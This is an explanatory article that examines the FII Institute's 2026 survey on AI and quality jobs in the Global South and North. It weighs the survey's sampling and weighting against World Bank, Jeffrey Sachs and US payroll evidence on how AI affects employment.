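# The FII Institute's 2026 survey on AI and jobs in the Global South and the Global North

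## The survey and what it found about AI and jobs

The PRIORITY Compass is a yearly international opinion survey by the FII Institute, a non-profit foundation in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The fifth edition, released in October 2026, covered more than 60,000 people in 32 countries. One question was whether artificial intelligence (AI) will create more quality jobs than it destroys. In the Global South (loosely, developing countries), 43 percent of respondents doubted that it will, compared with 70 percent in the Global North (loosely, rich countries). The most hopeful region was the Middle East and North Africa, where about 66 percent expected a net gain in quality jobs, according to The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026).

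A quality job usually means one with decent pay, security and conditions. The Institute did not define the phrase when it printed the statement in its previous edition, so respondents may have interpreted it differently. The 43 and 70 percent are people who do not believe that AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys. They include people who expect AI to change very little, or to create and destroy good jobs in equal number, as well as those who expect it to wreck the job market.

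### The FII Institute and its interest in AI

The Institute grew out of the Future Investment Initiative (FII), a yearly investment conference in Riyadh. Its founding partner is the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, chairs the Institute's board of trustees, according to its annual report (FII Institute, 2026). Rakan Tarabzoni, the Institute's chief operating officer, helped set it up in 2019 while he was the fund's head of corporate communications, according to a press kit (FII Institute, 2025). Richard Attias, who had earlier chaired the events arm of the advertising group Publicis and run an events company for the government of Dubai, was the Institute's chief executive in 2024 and acting chief executive in October 2025. A public relations firm listed both the Institute and the fund as clients in its *Supplemental Statement*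 (2026), a disclosure that US law requires from agents of foreign principals. Besides the fund, the Institute has strategic partners and a membership programme.

The FII Institute described itself as a foundation "with an investment arm" in its press release *AI Is Rewriting the Growth Model for Emerging Markets and Developing Economies* (2026), which announced a report by the economist Jeffrey Sachs on AI and growth in poorer countries. The Institute's four fields are AI and robotics, education, healthcare and sustainability. Its conferences exist largely so that investors can meet people with projects. In the Institute's *FII9 Factsheet* (2025), Penny Richards, then its chief executive, put the deals announced at past summits at $200 billion.

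The FII Institute, which found the Global South hopeful about AI, also brings capital to AI projects and is backed by a sovereign wealth fund. Public support for AI in the South helps anyone raising money to build it there. In his foreword to the 2025 report, Attias described a divide between an optimistic South and a pessimistic North, and a few lines later he offered the data to a conference "where ideas meet capital".

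None of this shows that the numbers are wrong. The Institute worked on the 2025 interviews with Ipsos, a commercial polling company with a reputation to protect. The Institute also published results that an investor in AI would not welcome. In 2025, 80 percent of respondents expected big technology companies to put profit before safety when they invest in AI, and 54 percent agreed that AI tools are a threat to society. A sponsor is more likely to influence which questions are asked and which answer leads the press release than how the answers are counted. The contrast between South and North therefore deserves a closer look than the Institute's summaries give it.

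### Five editions in five years

The first edition dates from 2022. Before 2024, the Institute's partners included the consultancy Accenture and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. Ipsos was the partner for 2024 and 2025. The FII Institute's *FII PRORITY Compass* (2023) drew on more than 50,000 respondents in 23 countries. For *FII PRIORITY Compass 2024* (2024), Ipsos questioned 50,700 people in 24 countries between 15 June and 27 July. The 2025 survey covered 61,316 people in 32 countries.

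The survey's growth makes its results hard to compare over time. Between 2024 and 2025, for instance, the share of respondents who thought their own lives were heading in the right direction rose from 60 to 76 percent, but the 2025 survey also covered eight more countries. Some of the rise may reflect a change in mood and some the different mix of countries, and the published averages do not separate the two.

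The FII Institute normally publishes its survey around the time of its autumn conference. It released the *FII PRIORITY Compass 2025 Full Report* (2025) on 28 October 2025 and presented the findings as setting the stage for that week's meeting of 7,500 leaders and investors in Riyadh. The 2026 conference was moved to 2027, but the survey results still came out in late October 2026. A week later, Princess Maha Al-Saud, writing on behalf of the Institute in *Capital must heed the street* (2026), focused on the cost of living, which 56 percent of respondents had ranked among their country's three most pressing problems. Ipsos was very probably the partner again, since Euronews, in *Ni las guerras ni la inmigración* (2026), credited the company with a 32-country study in which the cost of living was the world's main worry for a fifth year running.

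As of early December 2026, the FII Institute had published a full report on the fourth edition of the survey but not on the fifth. For the fifth, it had not released the field dates, the list of countries, the exact wording of the AI statements, the treatment of people with no opinion or the national results behind the 43 and 70 percent. The best guide to the method is therefore the fourth edition's report, *FII PRIORITY Compass 2025* (2025). That edition covered the same number of countries and about the same number of people, and it included a statement on AI and quality jobs that looks nearly identical. The Institute may have changed the survey since then.

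### How the 2025 edition worked

Ipsos carried out the 2025 interviews online between 1 August and 5 September, with adults aged 18 and over. It set quotas on gender, age, occupation, region and urban or rural residence. For example, if women under 35 are a fifth of a country's adults, the pollster keeps accepting them until they make up a fifth of the sample. Online pollsters usually find respondents through an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys.

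In a probability sample, by contrast, the pollster draws names or addresses at random from the whole population, so everyone, including people who would never join a panel, has a known chance of being selected. Statisticians can use that known chance to calculate a margin of error. A quota sample can match the population on age and sex but still differ from it in ways nobody set a quota for, such as interest in technology, which is a significant concern for an online survey about AI.

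The Institute acknowledged that its samples were not nationally representative in 13 countries, because fewer people there are online: Mexico, Colombia, Brazil, India, China, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Ghana, South Africa, Senegal, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. Respondents in these countries were more urban, more educated or better off than the population as a whole. All 13 are in the Southern group, so the gap between South and North may partly reflect who was online to answer.

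The list includes Saudi Arabia, where nearly everybody uses the internet, but leaves out Nigeria, where many people do not. The Institute also wrote that it had surveyed none of the least developed countries because so few of their people are online, although Senegal, which it did survey, is on the United Nations' list of them. The survey almost entirely leaves out the poorest countries, as well as the poorer people in many of the countries it includes. The Institute's claim to cover 66 percent of the world's population means only that 66 percent of people live in the countries surveyed, not that the respondents resemble them.

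The Institute assigned the countries to two groups by their level of economic and industrial development:

- **Global North** (13 countries, 28,300 interviews): Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Poland, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- **Global South** (19 countries, 33,016 interviews): Argentina, Brazil, China, Colombia, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Ivory Coast, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, South Africa, Türkiye and Vietnam.

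The meaning of the survey's figures depends on these lists. The "South" includes a high-income oil exporter, a manufacturing giant and several countries where most workers have no formal contract. Moving one or two countries to the other group would change both averages, but with 13 and 19 countries in the groups, closing the 27-point gap would take several such moves.

### What the averages average

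An average over countries depends on how much each country counts. In an invented example, Bigland has 90 million people, of whom 30 percent are doubters, and Smalland has 10 million, of whom 70 percent are. If each country counts equally, the average is 50 percent. If each person counts equally, it is 34 percent, because 27 million people in Bigland and 7 million in Smalland are doubters, out of 100 million in total. Both averages are correct, but the first describes the typical country and the second describes the typical person.

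In 2025 the Institute calculated its worldwide figures by counting each country equally, and it stated that it had not adjusted for population. The published numbers are consistent with this. On the quality-jobs statement, 35 percent agreed in the 13 Northern countries and 58 percent in the 19 Southern ones. Counting each country equally gives a worldwide figure of 48.7 percent, which rounds to the 49 percent in the report. Counting each interview equally would give 47.4 percent.

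If the Institute built the Southern average in the same way, Senegal counts as much as China, and China and India together make up only two nineteenths of the average, although well over half the people of those 19 countries live there. Weighting by population could move the 43 percent in either direction, but nobody outside the project can calculate how far without the national results. One hint is that in 2025 China, Nigeria and Kenya tied for the most favourable view of what AI had done for respondents' everyday lives, at 86 percent each. If Chinese opinion about jobs is similarly favourable, weighting by population would probably push the share of Southern doubters below 43 percent. The Chinese responses would still represent urban, connected people rather than the whole country.

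The average for the North also weights countries equally, so the United States and New Zealand each count for one thirteenth of it. The 70 percent is best understood as the level of doubt in a typical rich country on the Institute's list.

### Reading the 43, 70 and 66 percent

If 43 percent of Southern respondents are doubters, at most 57 percent can be believers, and fewer if the questionnaire allowed people to answer "don't know". In the 2025 report, agreement and disagreement with the quality-jobs statement add up to 100 percent in the South, in the North and overall. They do not for some other statements. For example, 68 percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed that governments should borrow more to deal with long-term challenges, which leaves 8 percent who did neither. So either respondents had to take a side on AI and jobs, or the Institute removed the undecided before calculating the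 percentages.

The way a pollster handles undecided people can change the result a lot. Imagine 100 people, of whom 40 expect a net gain in quality jobs, 30 doubt it and 30 have no idea. If the pollster drops the 30 who have no idea, 57 percent of the remaining 70 expect a gain and 43 percent doubt it. Those percentages match the Southern figures, even though only 40 percent of the whole group expects a gain. If the pollster instead makes everyone choose, the 30 undecided people will pick a side, perhaps on a whim. The published figures do not include how many people are undecided about the effect of AI on jobs.

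The figures on AI and jobs also do not distinguish strong views from weak ones. The Institute published separate "strongly" and "somewhat" figures for its question on whether life has meaning, but only the two totals for AI and jobs. A respondent who is certain that AI will make her career therefore counts the same as one who supposes that it might turn out all right.

In 2025 the Institute's Middle East and North Africa region consisted of Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, all of which were also in its Southern group. If that was still so in 2026, the most hopeful region is part of the South and raises its average. If 57 percent of Southern respondents agreed, 66 percent did so in the three Arab countries, and each country counted equally, the other 16 countries must have averaged about 55 percent. Leaving out the Arab countries would therefore narrow the gap with the North, where 30 percent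 agreed, only from 27 points to about 25.

The National's headline claim that the region "leads world" is based on a comparison between regions that mix countries from the North and the South. In 2025 the Asian average included Japan and South Korea along with India and Vietnam, and North America included Mexico. A region of three countries can come first even when individual countries elsewhere are more hopeful than any of the three. The region also leaves out much of the Middle East, since the 2025 survey had no respondents in the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Iraq or Jordan.

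A comparison with the year before is more informative, assuming the statement and the countries stayed the same. In 2025, the doubters were 42 percent of respondents in the South and 65 percent in the North. The Southern share rose by one point and the Northern share by five, widening the gap from 23 points to 27. The Southern change is negligible, since even a true random sample of 33,000 people would have a margin of error of about half a point in each year, and rounding could account for the rest. The Northern change is harder to dismiss as noise, but a quota sample has no proper margin of error, and a change in the panel could produce a shift of that size. Taken at face value, the results show that rich countries grew more pessimistic while opinion in the South stayed about the same. With the same 13 and 19 countries, the worldwide share of doubters would have risen from 51 percent to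 about 54.

### More jobs, good jobs and one's own job

Surveys about AI and work cover at least three different questions: whether AI will increase the number of jobs, whether it will increase the number of good jobs, and whether the respondent's own job is safe. A respondent's answer to one is a poor predictor of their answers to the others.

Suppose AI eliminates 100 jobs in a town, 20 of them good, and creates 30 new jobs, all good. The town then has 70 fewer jobs but 10 more good ones. A resident who correctly foresees this should say both that AI destroys more jobs than it creates and that it creates more quality jobs than it destroys. If she works at the town hospital, she may also say that her own job is secure. Her answer about quality jobs also depends on how she reads the statement. She will disagree with it if she compares the 30 new good jobs with all 100 lost jobs instead of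 only the 20 good ones.

The Institute's 2025 statement concerned good jobs: "Generative AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys." Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. It is narrower than AI as a whole and excludes most industrial robots. The statement gave no time span or place, so one respondent may have pictured their own country in five years and another the world in thirty. In its summary of the 2025 findings, the Institute described Southern respondents as more optimistic that AI "will create more jobs than it destroys", giving the same 58 and 35 percent but omitting the word "quality". The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, instead asked about job loss and job growth in the 37-country survey described by Lippert (2026) in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. A result on one of these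 questions cannot by itself confirm or refute a result on the other.

Respondents in 2025 were calmer about their own jobs, and the two groups' answers were much closer. The figures below are the percentages who agreed.

| 2025 edition | Global North | Global South | All 32 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys | 35 | 58 | 49 |
| My own job is safe from automation or AI | 60 | 66 | 64 |
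| AI has had a positive effect on my everyday life | 47 | 71 | 61 |

The gap is 23 points on quality jobs in general and 6 on the respondent's own job. In the North, 65 percent doubted the promise of good jobs, but 60 percent thought their own job was safe. If the same people answered both statements, at least a quarter of them must have held both views. These views are compatible, since people can think their own work is hard to automate and still worry about everybody else's, or about their children's.

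The 2025 sample included people over 65, many of whom presumably have no job to lose, and the report does not show whether Ipsos put the statement about their own jobs to them. The wording also combines AI with automation in general, so the answers don't distinguish a translator's fear of chatbots from a factory worker's fear of robots. Countries differed more than the group averages suggest. In South Korea, 58 percent lacked confidence that their job would survive, compared with 20 percent in Indonesia.

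A person's answer about quality jobs may also depend on what work is already available. In 2025, 48 percent of Southern respondents ranked unemployment among their country's top three priorities, compared with 18 percent in the North, and low wages were also a more common worry in the South. Where steady work is scarce, any job with a regular wage may count as a quality job. In Germany, where only 8 percent put unemployment among the top priorities, people probably expect more from a quality job. If so, some of the 27-point gap would reflect different standards rather than different forecasts. The survey had no question about what people meant by a quality job, so its results can't confirm this.

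The available 2026 results on people's own experience of AI are also more positive than the worldwide jobs figure. Al Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business daily, reported several of them in *مؤشر أولويات مبادرة مستقبل الاستثمار* (2026), an Arabic article on the new edition. Worldwide, 60 percent of respondents said AI had had a positive effect on their daily lives, compared with 72 percent in Saudi Arabia. The worldwide figure had been 61 percent in 2025, so it hardly changed in a year when doubts about jobs rose in the North.

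The Saudi figure stands out against the world average, but it would be ordinary for the Global South, where the average on the same question was already 71 percent in 2025. Many Saudi respondents still worried about unemployment, which 43 percent of them ranked among the country's three main concerns in 2026, second only to the cost of living. Most of them, 83 percent, also favoured global rules for AI.

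The Institute also asked whether people would pay for training in AI. Al Eqtisadiah reported that 57 percent would worldwide, and 72 percent in Saudi Arabia. The reported figures didn't include a price, and it is easy to say yes to an unnamed sum. Some of those willing to pay are surely optimists who expect the skill to earn them something, but a bookkeeper who thinks AI is about to take over her work has at least as good a reason to pay for a course.

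## The case that AI will bring developing countries more good jobs

In 2026 the World Bank and the economist Jeffrey Sachs each gave reasons why the hopeful respondents in the Global South could be right. The Bank argued that today's AI can replace few workers in developing countries, because most do manual rather than office work, and that it can supply expertise these countries lack. Sachs described economies decades from now in which AI raises export earnings and governments spend part of the proceeds on skilled jobs. Neither forecast how many quality jobs AI would create and destroy, which is what the PRIORITY Compass asked the public to judge.

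### How many jobs AI could replace or help

The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, publishes a long study of one development question each year. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is about AI and the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. When the Bank released the report in August, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said AI had "thrown developing economies a lifeline" (World Bank, 2026).

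The Bank's optimism about jobs is based on estimates of exposure, the share of jobs whose tasks generative AI could do or change. Automation means that AI does a task in place of a worker, while augmentation means that it helps a worker who still does the task and oversees the result. The estimates below are percentages of existing jobs, and the last row is what remains after subtracting the other two.

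| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate the job | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| AI could augment the job | 16.2 | 18.7 |
| Little or no exposure | 79.3 | 67.1 |

Generative AI could automate 45 of every 1,000 jobs in developing countries and make 162 more productive, or 3.6 jobs helped for each one automated. In rich countries the ratio is only 1.3, because a much larger share of jobs could be automated and only a slightly larger share made more productive.

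The estimates build on an index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. Its researchers used both experts and AI models to score nearly 30,000 tasks for how well generative AI could do them, according to the trade portal eTrade for all. They then combined the task scores for each occupation and used employment statistics to count the people working in it. If a clerk types up records, answers routine letters and files them, and all three tasks score high, the Bank would treat the job as one AI could automate. A sales manager's job would fall in the middle, among those AI could augment, if writing reports scored high but meeting customers scored low.

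Several groups of researchers have built such indices, and most rank occupations in much the same order. That agreement is reassuring about the ranking, but it doesn't show that any of the indices predicts what employers will do. The Bank warns that exposure is not the same as use and that the scores involve judgement. It calls the 4.5 percent of jobs "amenable to automation" in its report but "at risk" in its press release. The report's wording is closer to what the researchers measured, which is whether AI could do the work, not whether anyone will pay for it to.

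The index also takes its list of tasks from Poland, a high-income country, but an accountant in Accra may do different tasks from one in Warsaw. *Disruption without dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a background paper for the Bank's report, examined exposure in 135 countries. It used surveys of workers' skills and found that people in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the kind generative AI is best at, even in occupations that the index rates as highly exposed. An index that assumes the same tasks everywhere would therefore overstate both how many jobs AI could take in poorer countries and how many it could improve.

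A larger uncertainty is how long the automation figure will stay low. It covers only generative AI, as it was when the researchers scored the tasks. The World Bank also modelled a scenario in which AI learns routine manual work and could do or change more than half of the jobs in developing countries by 2035, including many in farms and factories. Capable robots would threaten farmers and market traders, whose kind of work now protects them from chatbots.

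### Small AI and scarce expertise

The Bank expects the gains to come largely from what it calls small AI, meaning tools that work where electricity, internet access and good devices are scarce. Some run on a phone without a connection because the model has few parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Others do a single job, such as recognising a crop disease from a photograph. The Bank also counts services that use a large model in a distant data centre, if people can use them by text message or voice call from a basic phone.

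Developing countries have too few doctors, farm advisers and trained teachers, and training more takes years. Cheap AI tools let people with less training do part of an expert's work. In Bangladesh, AI for medical images let clinics screen nearly 40 percent more patients a day for a diabetic eye disease. Nuru, an app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than the advisers who normally visit farmers. Such tools are also getting easier to run. In 2022 a model needed 540 billion parameters to match the first ChatGPT, but by 2024 it needed only 3.8 billion.

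The best-measured example in teaching is Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in Ghana use by text message. Owen Henkel and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. Students used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, or about 35 hours if they missed none. Their scores rose by roughly what students normally learn in a year. Running the tutor cost about $5 per student.

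That is a large effect on test scores for the money, but nobody has yet followed these students into work. The trial does support the Bank's point about scarcity. A student who has no human tutor gains a tutor without putting anybody out of work, whereas a similar program in a rich country might compete with paid tutors.

The evidence on businesses bears more directly on jobs, and it is more mixed. Nearly 90 percent of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half of all workers are self-employed. If AI could give these businesses competent advice on stock, customers and marketing, it could raise many people's incomes. Researchers in Kenya tried this with an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results, but those who had been struggling did worse. The weaker owners couldn't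 tell good advice from bad and tended to follow generic suggestions that did not suit them, while the stronger ones kept asking questions until they got something useful.

Start-ups may be better placed to benefit. In a study of young firms in middle- and high-income countries, an accelerator programme told some of them how other firms had used AI successfully. Adoption rose by 44 percent and revenues almost doubled. Firms that grow this quickly often hire, but firms in an accelerator are more ambitious and better connected than a typical market stall.

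### Sachs's route from cheap labour to skilled services

Sachs set out his argument in *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026), which the FII Institute released on 24 March during its Miami conference, as part of a series with Columbia University. Columbia's Center for Sustainable Development also lists the report on its page *AI & the Future of Work*, among the work of a task force on macroeconomics. Because the FII Institute also published the survey that found the South hopeful, Sachs's arguments for hope, whatever their merits, are not independent confirmation of the survey.

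Sachs begins with how Japan, then South Korea and Taiwan, and then coastal China developed. They used cheap labour to make goods for export and moved on to more demanding products as they gained skills and capital. Governments elsewhere tried to follow by attracting foreign makers of clothes and electronics. He argues that AI and robots are closing this route, because a factory with few workers saves little by moving to a country with low wages.

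Most developing countries have few factory jobs to lose this way, but they would lose the chance to create more later. Manufacturing employs 7.4 percent of workers in Sub-Saharan Africa and 10.8 percent in South America, compared with 22 percent in Vietnam.

The Bank is less sure that the route is closing. Machines that cut and sew clothes have existed for decades, but factories in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Vietnam seldom use them because workers cost less. Sachs could answer that low wages in Dhaka won't protect jobs there if a European clothing chain starts buying from an automated factory closer to home. How soon that happens depends on the price of robots, which Sachs doesn't estimate.

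In Sachs's alternative, export growth comes from farming, mining, energy and factories that process local raw materials, such as battery plants near lithium mines. AI raises output in all of these industries, but they need few workers, and Sachs expects AI to speed up job losses in subsistence farming and mining. The industries instead provide foreign currency and tax revenue. Most of the new jobs are in construction, healthcare, teaching, public administration, tourism and the arts.

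Sachs expects these services to keep hiring because they are hard to automate and because so many people lack them. Every building site is different, and patients and pupils need human contact. He cites a World Health Organization projection that Africa will be short of 6.1 million health workers by 2030. The continent's cities will also gain more than a billion residents by 2050. He predicts no shortage of opportunities in skilled work for decades.

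A farmer needs schooling to become a nurse, so the plan depends on education. Only about 30 percent of children in Sub-Saharan Africa finish upper-secondary school. Sachs estimates that good schooling for every child would cost a low-income country at least 10 percent of its national income each year, compared with about 4 percent in a rich country, because poor countries have more children per working adult and pay teachers well above the average wage. He wants governments to borrow the money for thirty years or more and repay it from the taxes of better-educated workers. Doctors, nurses, teachers and engineers who trained at public expense and then moved abroad would pay an extra tax until they had covered the cost of their training.

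He supports this with a model of a typical low-income African country. In the model, public debt climbs to about 120 percent of national income in the 2040s and returns to zero by 2063. The economy grows by 8 percent a year for forty years, compared with 4.7 percent without the investment, and becomes about 22 times as large instead of six times. Very few countries have grown so fast for so long, and the government would still owe the debt if growth fell well short of 8 percent.

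Sachs's examples also raise doubts about how good some of the jobs would be. He writes that Nigeria's film industry employs more than a million people, directly and indirectly, and that these "are not precarious gig jobs". But he puts the industry's contribution to the Nigerian economy at about $1.4 billion, which is less than $1,400 per worker a year, and wages can only be part of that. Even if the 300,000 people who work directly in film produced the whole sum, it would be about $4,700 each. Some of them surely earn a decent living, but the average does not suggest a million quality jobs.

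Sachs calls the essay a sketch and asks readers not to treat it as "a set of calibrated predictions". Much of it is a plan in which AI supplies the extra output, but governments have to tax the mines, build the schools and hire the nurses.

### When higher productivity creates jobs

The Bank and Sachs both expect AI to make workers more productive, but that can either increase or reduce the number of jobs. Employment in an industry equals its total output divided by output per worker, so it rises only if demand grows faster than output per worker.

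Suppose a group of private clinics has 100 health workers who each see 10 patients a day, 1,000 in all. An AI tool raises productivity by 20 percent, so each worker can now see 12. If demand rises by 10 percent, the clinics have 1,100 patients a day and need about 92 workers, so eight people lose their jobs even though the clinics are busier. If demand rises by 40 percent, the clinics have 1,400 patients a day and need about 117 workers, so they hire 17. Employment stays the same only if demand also rises by 20 percent.

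Lower prices could bring in the extra patients. If wages are the clinics' only cost and don't change, and the clinics pass on all of the saving, their fee falls by a sixth. A 20 percent rise in visits then leaves patients' total spending unchanged. For the clinics to hire anybody, patients must spend more in total than before. Families who used to go without care might well spend more, if they have the money. Demand for staple foods responds less to price, because people who already have enough rice buy little more of it when it gets cheaper. That is one reason to expect higher farm productivity to reduce the number of farmers, unless the extra crops can be exported.

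In public services, hiring depends on the budget rather than on customers' spending. A health ministry with money for 100 nurses employs 100 nurses, even if AI lets each of them treat 12 patients instead of 10. Patients benefit, but hiring more nurses requires more money. The shortage of 6.1 million health workers measures need, which creates jobs only when somebody pays for the work. Sachs accepts this and names public finance and training, not technology, as the limits on hiring in healthcare, which is why much of his essay is about taxes and bonds.

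The Bank points out that AI can also create new kinds of work, which would add to the jobs in the example. So far, these new jobs are mostly in rich countries. In the first half of 2025, the share of online job advertisements that listed AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income countries.

The survey question also concerns the quality of jobs, not just their number. The Bank expects AI to open some occupations to people with less training. That would help those who get in, but more people would compete for each post, which could hold down pay. A country could therefore gain many jobs but few that its people would call good.

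Past employment figures don't settle the question either. Between 2012 and 2023, the industries most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in developing countries, but ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so nearly all of that growth came before employers had generative AI. The World Bank acknowledges that definitive evidence of AI "generating more and better jobs" is hard to find.

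### Electricity, internet access and skills

A worker can't benefit from AI without access to it. In low-income countries, less than half the population has electricity and only about a quarter has internet access. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. Even among internet users, nearly 25 percent in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries. Exposure to AI is only about three times as high in rich countries, so the kind of work people do explains only a small part of this 36-fold difference.

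These shortages limit the benefits of AI more than they limit job losses. The ILO warned that disruption in developing countries may come faster than the gains. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reporting on the study by Gmyrek and colleagues, said that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often online already, while those it could help often lack a reliable connection. For example, a bank in Lagos can add AI to the computer a clerk already uses, but a village teacher may have to wait for affordable mobile coverage. The job losses recorded so far in developing countries fit this pattern, as they are small overall and concentrated in office work.

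The warning weakens the Bank's most encouraging comparison, that AI could augment 16.2 percent of jobs and automate 4.5 percent. If all the workers in the 4.5 percent are online but fewer than about 28 percent of those in the 16.2 percent have a usable connection, AI could automate more jobs than it could augment. The share with a usable connection is probably higher than 28 percent across all developing countries, but it may not be in the poorest ones.

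The Bank itself expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, and it attributes about two thirds of the difference to slower adoption in developing economies. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI lifts yearly potential growth from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced ones.

The Bank's immediate answer to the objection is small AI. Rori, for example, works on basic phones and weak networks. Another service, Ask Viamo Anything, answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so its users don't need internet access or the ability to read. Small AI is a good answer for some tasks, but the Bank concedes that small models do less than large ones, especially on complicated problems, and that designing tools around poor infrastructure limits what they can achieve.

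As a longer-term solution, the Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2030 through a programme called Mission 300. The Bank also urges governments to spend on schools, affordable internet access and data in local languages. For internet access, price and skills matter as much as equipment, since about 3.1 billion of the 3.4 billion people without mobile internet live where there is already a signal. Where local tools would not make a profit, the Bank wants governments to help pay for them, as India did when it gave Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 advanced chips to develop models for Indian languages.

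The Bank also argues that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies did. Lower-income countries got the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones and the internet about 20 years after, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a business around one, and few of those early users were in the poorest countries. Based on the pattern of earlier technologies, the Bank projects that use in developing countries will grow more than tenfold by 2035, but even then the gap with rich countries would widen. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

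## The case that AI will destroy more good jobs than it creates

AI could destroy more good jobs than it creates even if total employment grows, because the new jobs may be worse than the old ones. In rich countries, some employers are hiring fewer young people for office work. In developing countries, AI could take over outsourced office work, keep factories in rich countries and send profits to foreign suppliers. The strongest evidence of harm so far concerns young Americans, although economists disagree about how much of that harm is due to AI.

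### Office work and the first job

Earlier waves of automation mostly replaced routine manual and clerical work, but generative AI can write text and code, which many office workers do for a living. Sachs wrote in the FII Institute's *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) that language models have spread first in customer support, marketing, software, consulting, law and finance, which employ many graduates. Rich countries have more of this work, which is why the World Bank considers their jobs about three times as likely to be open to automation as jobs in poorer countries. Office jobs in rich countries usually come with a salary and a contract, so most people would consider them good jobs.

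Beginners are most at risk. A new graduate mainly knows what textbooks and manuals teach, and language models have learned from the same books. An experienced lawyer also knows which clients exaggerate and when to settle, which people rarely write down. Employers find it easier, too, to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone.

Suppose an accounting firm has 100 accountants. Ten leave each year, and ten graduates replace them. If AI lets the firm hire only five graduates a year, it has 85 accountants after three years without dismissing anyone. If the 15 graduates it didn't hire all find work in shops and cafés, total employment hasn't fallen, but there are 15 fewer good jobs. The damage may also grow, since some of those graduates would have become the firm's senior accountants.

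### Sachs's review of the American evidence

The Institute released Sachs's report on college-educated Americans in January 2026, two months before his hopeful essay on developing countries. The report is a short review of other people's experiments, freelance-market studies, official statistics and polls.

In one experiment, a company gave customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The agents resolved 14 to 15 percent more issues per hour, and the least experienced improved by over 30 percent. In another, professionals with ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40 percent faster, and judges rated their work 18 percent better. Sachs found no sign that pay had risen to match, so he concluded that employers kept most of the gain. The customer-support assistant makes novices more useful, but it also lets the company answer the same number of customers with fewer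 of them.

Freelancers have no employer to protect them, and their losses came early. After ChatGPT's release, writers on online platforms got about 2 percent fewer contracts a month and earned about 5 percent less than freelancers in less exposed fields. People who made images lost 3.7 percent of their jobs and 9.4 percent of their income. These losses are modest for workers whose output is closest to what a chatbot produces, but today's models are far better than those of 2023.

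Sachs concluded from this and other evidence that the United States is moving from skill-biased to capital-biased technical change. Skill-biased change raises the pay of educated workers relative to everyone else, while capital-biased change moves income from workers of every kind to the owners of companies and machines. If he is right, a degree will no longer protect people as it did when computers arrived.

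His figures on capital are a weak basis for blaming AI, because generative AI cannot have caused changes that came decades before it. Workers' share of US national income fell by about 5 percentage points between the mid-1970s and the 2010s. Prosek Partners (2026), the public relations firm that offered the report to journalists, made this problem worse by telling them that AI was shifting income towards capital and mentioning a 6 percent rise in profits. In the report, the rise is from about 16 percent of national output in 1950–1970 to about 22 percent since 2000.

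Sachs was more careful than the publicity. He reported a Danish study of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, which found no significant effect on employment, earnings or hours by late 2024. He also wrote that there was no overall collapse in graduates' jobs or wages, and that graduates still earned about 80 percent more than people who had only finished high school. He treated young Americans' pessimism about AI as a useful sign of what is coming, but their opinions can't establish whether they are right.

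### Young workers in American payroll records

Better evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They scored each occupation by how many of its tasks language models could do, then sorted the occupations into five groups from least to most exposed.

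Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The number in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. That gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

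Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell because firms hired fewer of them, as in the accounting firm. They did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in employment among that 57 percent removes less than 0.7 percent of all jobs in the sample, which is easy to miss in a growing economy.

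The researchers also had Anthropic's data on whether people use its model, Claude, to do tasks outright or to help with them. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude often did the task outright. It didn't fall in the same way where Claude mostly helped, and workers over 40 in those occupations did slightly better than others. This pattern is the best reason to suspect AI, because there is no obvious reason for a general slump in hiring to depend on how people use a chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their findings early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

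There were fewer jobs for young people, but those who were hired got jobs about as good as before. Basic pay changed little, whatever the level of exposure to AI, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

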